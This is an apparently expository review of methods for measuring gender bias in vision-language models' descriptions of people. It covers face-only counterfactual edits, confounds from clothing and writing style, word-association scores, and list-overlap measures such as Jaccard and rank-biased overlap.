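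Some philosophers doubt that anyone can vary gender while keeping everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, discuss a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate programmes accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to competitive ones. A standard causal analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate, and estimates the effect of sex with department held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the two aren't separate, because people's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what being male or female means in society.

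They compare this to being Catholic. If someone measured the effect of Catholicism while holding constant belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and the authority of the Pope, it is unclear what would be left to measure. Those beliefs and practices are not merely effects of Catholicism, because they make it what it is. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that researchers must specify what a social category is before discussing what it causes.

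Hair, makeup and clothes raise the same difficulty. Hirota and colleagues count objects as features unrelated to gender, but one of their example object lists includes "skirt", which is one of the main ways people recognise a woman. If researchers keep the skirt constant between pictures of a woman and a man, they have to decide whether the man wears one too.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose that a model uses "elegant" in these shares of its descriptions:

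| Clothes | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a suit | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Everyone in a dress | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Half the women in dresses, all the men in suits | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

An audit that used pictures of people in suits would find no bias, one that used dresses would find a large bias, and one that used ordinary photographs would find something in between. Each result would be correct for the pictures used. Holding clothes constant therefore doesn't give a neutral answer, because the result depends on which clothes the auditor chooses.

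Weinberger (2021) replies in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* that experiments on discrimination usually change a signal of a person's race, such as the name on an application, rather than the race itself. Researchers can change a name and nothing else. Whether a name counts as a signal of race is partly a social and moral question, which the experiment alone can't settle. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have since questioned the related step of defining the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race and then equating that with discrimination. Calling the attribute "perceived gender" therefore doesn't end the dispute.

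Weinberger's reply seems strong enough to justify the experiments on vision-language models. A model receives only pixels and a prompt, so it makes sense to ask which pixels change its words. But the critics are right about how to describe the results, because these experiments don't isolate gender itself. A study that changes faces measures the effect of faces, and one that also changes hair and clothes measures the combined effect of all three.

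### Changing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to change only people's faces while keeping their clothes, pose and background the same. They started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and used a Google image editor to give each person ten faces, one for each combination of five races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then answered questions about the 480 pictures.

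Gender still made a difference. When asked to choose a salary bracket from the picture alone, four of the five models gave men higher salaries on average, and the fifth gave nearly everyone the same answer. The effect was smaller than in ordinary photographs, at least for Gemini. Chen and colleagues measured how far Gemini's answers for each gender differed from its answers overall. For salary, the difference was 44% smaller for women and 59% smaller for men than in an existing set of uncontrolled photographs. For education, it was 79% smaller for women and 88% smaller for men. The two sets show different people, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the controls, but the results suggest that much of the gap in ordinary photographs comes from something other than the face.

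Chen and colleagues also checked the edits, which BASIC's filters did not do:

- **Location of the changes.** The average difference between pictures was about six times as large inside the face area as outside it.
- **Expression.** A model labelled each face as smiling, neutral or serious, and 12.1% differed from the most common expression for their photograph. Removing them left the results of a question about whom the model would feel comfortable approaching almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94).
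- **Mismatched bodies.** A woman's face on a man's body could look odd and affect the answers. The salary gap was 11% when the new face matched the gender of the original person and 15% when it didn't, so mismatches seem to enlarge the gap but don't create it.

The expression check would be more useful if it reported women and men separately. An overall rate of 12% would matter little if it were the same for both, but it could matter a lot if most of the changed faces were women who had started to smile. Chen and colleagues also concede that edits sometimes altered hair, collars or apparent age, and they describe their findings as applying to this editing method.

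None of their tasks involved free description, so they can't show whether "elegant" depends on the face or the clothes. A study could test this by editing the face and clothes separately to produce four versions of each photograph: a woman in a suit, a woman in a dress, a man in a suit and a man in a dress. Descriptions of those versions would provide real percentages for suits and dresses to replace the invented ones.

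## Comparing word lists from models that write differently

Suppose two models describe the same pictures, and one model's list for women starts with "elegant" while the other's starts with "blouse". The second model may not associate elegance with women, or it may hardly ever call anyone elegant. The lists alone can't show which is true, because models differ in how much they write, what they mention and how varied their vocabulary is.

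### What models mention and leave out

In *How LLMs See People*, Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026) compared two models that are also in the BASIC study, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They used photographs from CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and prompted the models for an objective description covering facial features, body type, posture, clothing and accessories. With function words excluded, Llama's most frequent words were "hair", "woman", "man", "face" and "dark", and Qwen's were "hair", "posture", "body", "accessories" and "wearing". Three of Qwen's five words come from the prompt, so it seems to have used the prompt as an outline. Qwen rarely mentioned gender, although it would name a likely gender, with caveats, when asked directly.

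This difference could explain part of the BASIC results. If words such as "woman" and "he" affect the scores, a model that uses them often will show a larger gender difference than one that writes "the person". Llama 11B's competence difference was about eight times as large as Qwen 72B's. The two studies used different prompts, so checking this explanation would require counting the gender words in the BASIC descriptions.

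Roxo and colleagues collected 1,000 descriptions from Llama but only 300 from Qwen, and they don't say whether they showed both models the same faces. The difference in sample size probably matters little, since 300 of Llama's descriptions gave nearly the same results as all 1,000. A bigger problem is that they used a different method for each model. They grouped Qwen's words by how often the words appeared in the same sentence. This method gave muddled groups for Llama's short, bullet-like sentences, so they instead counted words that occurred within five words of each other. Their finding that Qwen's topics are more clearly separated therefore rests on comparing two different measurements.

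Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, found a similar difference in commercial systems. They asked GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok for two Spanish captions for each of 50 fashion pictures. GPT-4o and Grok each left gender out of both captions for 10% of the pictures, and Copilot did so for 50%. The real difference is probably larger, because the prompts differed. They asked GPT-4o and Grok to describe "the person", but asked Copilot to describe "the man or woman" because the neutral wording had consistently produced neutral captions from Copilot.

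Copilot left out gender for 16 of the 25 women and 9 of the 25 men. With so few pictures, the difference could be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09). Copilot was also inconsistent, giving six pictures one gendered caption and one neutral one.

In Spanish, adjectives agree with their nouns, so leaving out a person's gender can also change the adjective. A serious man is "un hombre serio" and a serious woman is "una mujer seria", but a serious person of any gender is "una persona seria". A model that writes "persona" will use "seria" for men too. Unless researchers merge the two forms, the word will look strongly gendered in one model and neutral in another only because of grammar.

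### Length and distinctive words

The same model can write captions of very different lengths depending on the prompt. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, published in September 2026, tested six models on one-sentence captions, with and without example captions in the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision wrote about 21 words per caption without examples and 10 to 12 with them. Its bias score, the rate of gender errors for men minus the rate for women in percentage points, was −0.09 without examples. The score was 2.14 with eight examples showing women and −1.88 with eight showing men, although the captions were almost the same length in both cases (10.1 and 10.5 words). Caption length didn't correspond to bias in the other models either.

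The study counted a caption with no gender word as correct, so a model that always wrote "person" would get a perfect score. When the researchers replaced the example photographs with synthetic images, bias fell, but most models also mentioned gender less often, which could have explained the drop. The researchers therefore checked only the captions that mentioned gender, and still found less bias in three of the four models tested.

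*VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of word lists. Huang and colleagues used 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Six systems described each photograph 16 times. The researchers then ranked the words with Marked Words, the z-score method. The table shows the average description length and the words listed for women, leaving out gender words such as "she" and "female".

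| System | Tokens per description | Words for women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 140 | hijab, makeup, blouse, blazer |
| GPT-4o | 109 | hair, hijab, back, blazer, blouse, styled |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 64 | blazer, hair, hijab, styled, nurses, blouse |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61 | long, hijab, hair, blouse, ponytail, young |
| Llama 3.2 | 61 | back, pulled, ponytail, blazer, long, hijab, necklace |
| Midjourney | 35 | hijab, nurse, muslim, womancore |

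Nearly all of these words concern clothes, hair or jobs, and "elegant" and "beauty" don't appear. The BASIC lists look different largely because Choi and colleagues filtered them for warmth and competence. The Llama 3.2 family is in both studies, and its lists include "loving" and "generous" in one and "ponytail" and "necklace" in the other.

Many of the words may accurately describe the images. "Hijab" is on every list, probably because one of the five racial groups was Middle Eastern. "Nurse" is harder to explain this way, since the collection has as many male nurses as female ones. "Womancore" reflects the style of Midjourney, an image generator whose descriptions often read like prompts for making a similar picture.

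Differences in output length don't explain which word lists overlap most. GPT-4o wrote 70% more than LLaVA, yet their lists share five of seven distinct words. LLaVA and Llama wrote almost the same amount, but their lists share only two of 11 distinct words, "blazer" and "hijab".

All these systems are old, and no published study seems to have ranked the words that a model released in 2026 writes about pictures of women. The September study includes Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025, but it measures gender errors. Marin-Llobet and colleagues published their experiments in 2026, but they compared internal activations with a fixed list of gender words. *HumanVQA* tested GPT-6-Luna on questions with correct answers, which are a poor measure of its choice of adjectives. It is therefore unknown how current models' lists differ from the older ones.

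### What style does to the scores

A word that a model never writes has no association score. Smoothing can hide this. If researchers add 0.5 to every count and the model wrote equal amounts about women and men, a missing word gets a z-score of exactly 0, the same as a word that the model uses equally for both. The word's absence is some evidence of how often the model uses it, but not of whether the model would use it more for women. A word that the model would use three times on average in a collection of that size has only a 5% chance of not appearing at all.

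Longer descriptions usually contain more rare words, which can fill a PMI list by chance. Suppose a model uses some words five times each, regardless of gender. About one in 32 will occur only for women and reach the PMI ceiling. A model with 64 such words would have about two at the ceiling, while a wordier model with 640 would have about 20, enough to fill a top-20 list.

The z-score doesn't have that problem, but it grows with the amount of text. GPT-4V wrote four times as many tokens as Midjourney about the same photographs. If a word made up the same share of both systems' text and was equally associated with women in both, its z-score would be twice as high for GPT-4V.

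Using more varied vocabulary lowers a model's z-scores but can add words to its PMI list. In the invented example from earlier, a model used "elegant" 120 times for women and 40 times for men, which gave a z-score of 6.0. Suppose another model splits those uses equally between "elegant" and "stylish". Each word then has 60 uses for women and 20 for men, and its z-score is 4.2. Each word's PMI is still 0.585, so the two words take up two places on the PMI list instead of one. The second model therefore looks less biased by z-score and more biased by the number of such words on its PMI list, although it praises women's appearance as often as the first.

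When a model leaves out gender, the effect on the word list depends on how researchers extract the words. If they take the gender label from the image, "elegant" counts as a word for women even when the text says "the person". But a method that collects only adjectives attached to "woman" and "man", as Hoyle and colleagues did with books, would miss most of what Qwen wrote about the CelebA faces.

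A top-20 list always has 20 words, however rarely the model used them. The list from a model that avoids judgements and almost never praises people can therefore look as full of praise as the list from a model that praises people in every reply.

### Measuring the overlap between lists

The simplest measure of agreement between two lists is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that appear on both lists by the number of different words on either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same words. Among the top five warmth words for women in BASIC, the two Llama models share only "strong". Their lists contain nine different words, so the index is 1/9, or 0.11. InstructBLIP 13B and Qwen 72B share "beauty" and "manner" out of eight different words, which gives 0.25.

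Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, four share two words, nine share one and 15 share none. Ten of the 13 pairs with any overlap share the word "beauty". Models from the same family also share few words, and the two Qwen models share none.

Chance overlap depends on how many words pass the filter. For InstructBLIP 13B, only 34 warmth words did. Two random sets of five words drawn from the same 34 would share at least two words about 15% of the time, compared with only 2% for sets drawn from 100. An index of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of similarity when the lists come from 34 words, but fairly good evidence when they come from 100.

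Filters can also leave lists of different lengths. For images of Latino people, both Llama models have 20 warmth words, Qwen 7B has 16 and InstructBLIP 13B has 15. Even if all 15 InstructBLIP words were on one of the Llama lists, the index would be only 0.75.

The Jaccard index ignores order, so it treats a word that ranks first on both lists like one that ranks fifth on both. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. Corsi (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, notes that researchers often use it to compare search engines, and that it works when two rankings have only some items in common or when only the top of each is known. Its formula is

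RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p A₂ + p² A₃ + …)

where A_d is the number of words shared by the first d places of both lists, divided by d. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the first few places. These are the values of A_d for the two BASIC pairs:

| Places compared | Llama 11B and 90B | InstructBLIP 13B and Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
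| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the lists kept agreeing at the same rate as in their first five places, the overlap with p at 0.8 would be 0.11 for the Llama models and 0.58 for the other pair. The second figure is much higher than that pair's Jaccard index because both lists rank "beauty" first. Lowering p to 0.5 would raise that figure to 0.76, so the value of p needs to be reported.

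Rank-biased overlap suits PMI lists poorly because it puts the most weight on the highest-ranked words, and rare words with unreliable scores often rank near the top of a PMI list. It makes more sense for lists ranked by z-score.

Ties are another difficulty. Corsi found that the overlap can change substantially depending on how ties are handled, and that researchers had often broken them at random or by an arbitrary feature such as a document's ID. Ties at the cutoff also affect the Jaccard index. For example, "cheerful", "trusting" and "kindness" tie for eighth place on Llama 11B's list. The index between its top eight words and InstructBLIP 7B's is 0.23 if "cheerful" takes the last place and 0.14 if "trusting" or "kindness" does.

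### A comparison that could be defended

A fair comparison needs several safeguards, and each one discards something.

| Step | What it fixes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Same images and prompts | Differences between collections or questions | How each model responds to the prompts its own users write |
| Equal text length | Extra rare words and higher z-scores from wordy models | Some of the text, and the effect of length on readers |
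| Shared vocabulary | Missing scores for words that one model never writes | Words that only one model uses |
| Merged word forms | Scores split between forms, and repeated entries | Differences in meaning between forms |
| Resampled intervals | Rankings based on a few uses | A clear order among words with similar scores |
| Shuffled gender labels | Apparent associations that arise by chance | Differences too small to distinguish from chance |

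Researchers need to use the same images for every model because the direction of a model's bias can depend on the pictures. In the September 2026 study, three of the six models made more gender errors for men on one photograph collection and more for women on the other. Hirota and colleagues found that even altering the background can change a bias score. Researchers also need to keep the prompt the same, even when a model gives dull answers. Changing it for one model, as Villalba-Osés and colleagues did for Copilot, hides the difference in style that a comparison should report. It is better to use several prompts for every model and publish a list for each. Refusals should be counted separately.

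Researchers can equalise length in several ways. Asking for 50 words is easy, but not all models will comply, and a short answer may leave out details that a normal one would include. Cutting every description after 50 words removes the ending. This could matter for Llama 11B, whose frequent words in the CelebA descriptions include "overall", "adds", "touch" and "elegance". These look like parts of a closing remark about the person's general impression, where a stereotype is most likely to appear. Drawing 50 words at random from each description avoids this problem, and researchers can repeat the draw many times and average the scores. They would have to identify which words refer to the person before drawing, because a random selection lacks the grammar that shows this.

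The shared vocabulary could consist of all words that every model used at least 30 times. This list shrinks with each model added, and it would leave out "womancore" and probably "loving", so researchers should also show each model's own list. Because the choice of vocabulary can affect the result, they should repeat the comparison with a different one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues did this with their gender words, replacing the main list first with family roles and pronouns and then with first names alone.

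Merging word forms requires the original counts, because two PMI scores can't be combined without knowing how often each form occurs. Software can merge "skillful" with "skillfully" fairly safely. Merging "secure" with "secured" is riskier, because the two are associated with opposite genders in Qwen 7B and the merged word might show no association. Merging synonyms such as "elegant" and "stylish" takes even more judgement, and is best done as a second analysis so readers can see what it changes.

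When researchers resample images to get intervals, they should use the same resampled images for both models. An unusual picture that leads both models to write "elegant" then affects both scores, and much of its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. The interval for this difference is a more sensitive test of whether the models differ on that word than comparing two separate intervals by eye.

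Overlap measures also need a baseline, which researchers could get by splitting the scenes in half, making a list from each half for the same model, and measuring how well the two lists agree. If Llama 11B's two lists shared only one of their top five words, its index of 0.11 with Llama 90B would be no evidence that the models differ. Choi and colleagues don't report such a check, so the low overlaps in BASIC could come from real differences between the models or from unstable rankings.

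### Measuring how biased a model is

Even a perfect overlap would show only that two models favour the same words for women, not how often they use them. "Beauty" is the top warmth word for both InstructBLIP 13B and Qwen 72B, and 93% and 86% of its uses, respectively, are for women. But users would have very different experiences if one model wrote it in one of every 500 descriptions of women and the other in one of every five.

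Researchers need a score that covers many words to compare the strength of associations, such as their average size. Chance alone keeps this average above zero. In August 2025, Konavoor and colleagues estimated the chance level for four matching models by shuffling the gender labels. In one model, the average was 0.42 with the real labels and 0.21 with shuffled ones. Across all four models, the average with real labels was 1.84 to 2.00 times the average with shuffled labels, so chance alone could produce about half of the apparent association.

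The method is sound, but the paper's numbers should be read with caution because five of its six average scores for categories of work fall outside their own confidence intervals.

The same check works for written descriptions, where it can reverse a ranking of models. In an invented example, two models write equal amounts about women and men. A word's gap is the difference between 50% and the share of its uses that describe women. The typical gap is the square root of the average squared gap. If a word's uses are independent and unrelated to gender, its typical gap after n uses is 50/√n percentage points.

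| Model | Uses of each word | Typical gap, real labels | Typical gap, shuffled labels | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 10 | 18.0 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Plain | 160 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 11.3 |

The correction subtracts the squared gaps before taking the square root because random errors combine by adding their squares. The wordy model looks more biased at first, but most of its gap comes from using each word so few times. After the correction, the plain model has the larger gap.

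A ratio like Konavoor and colleagues' is less suitable for comparing strength, because it grows with the amount of data. The plain model's ratio is 3.0 here, but it would be about 9 with ten times as many images, even if the model's habits stayed the same. For real descriptions, shuffling whole groups of related images works better than the formula, since repeated words make chance gaps larger.

Shuffling the labels can't show why a model's words differ, because it breaks any link between the labels and clothes as well as the link between the labels and gender.

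The corrected gap also treats rare and common words alike. Researchers should therefore report how many more times per 1,000 descriptions each model uses a word for women than for men, in both the full text and the equalised samples. The full-text figure is needed because a model that writes twice as much may show readers twice as many of these words, and equalising the samples removes that difference.
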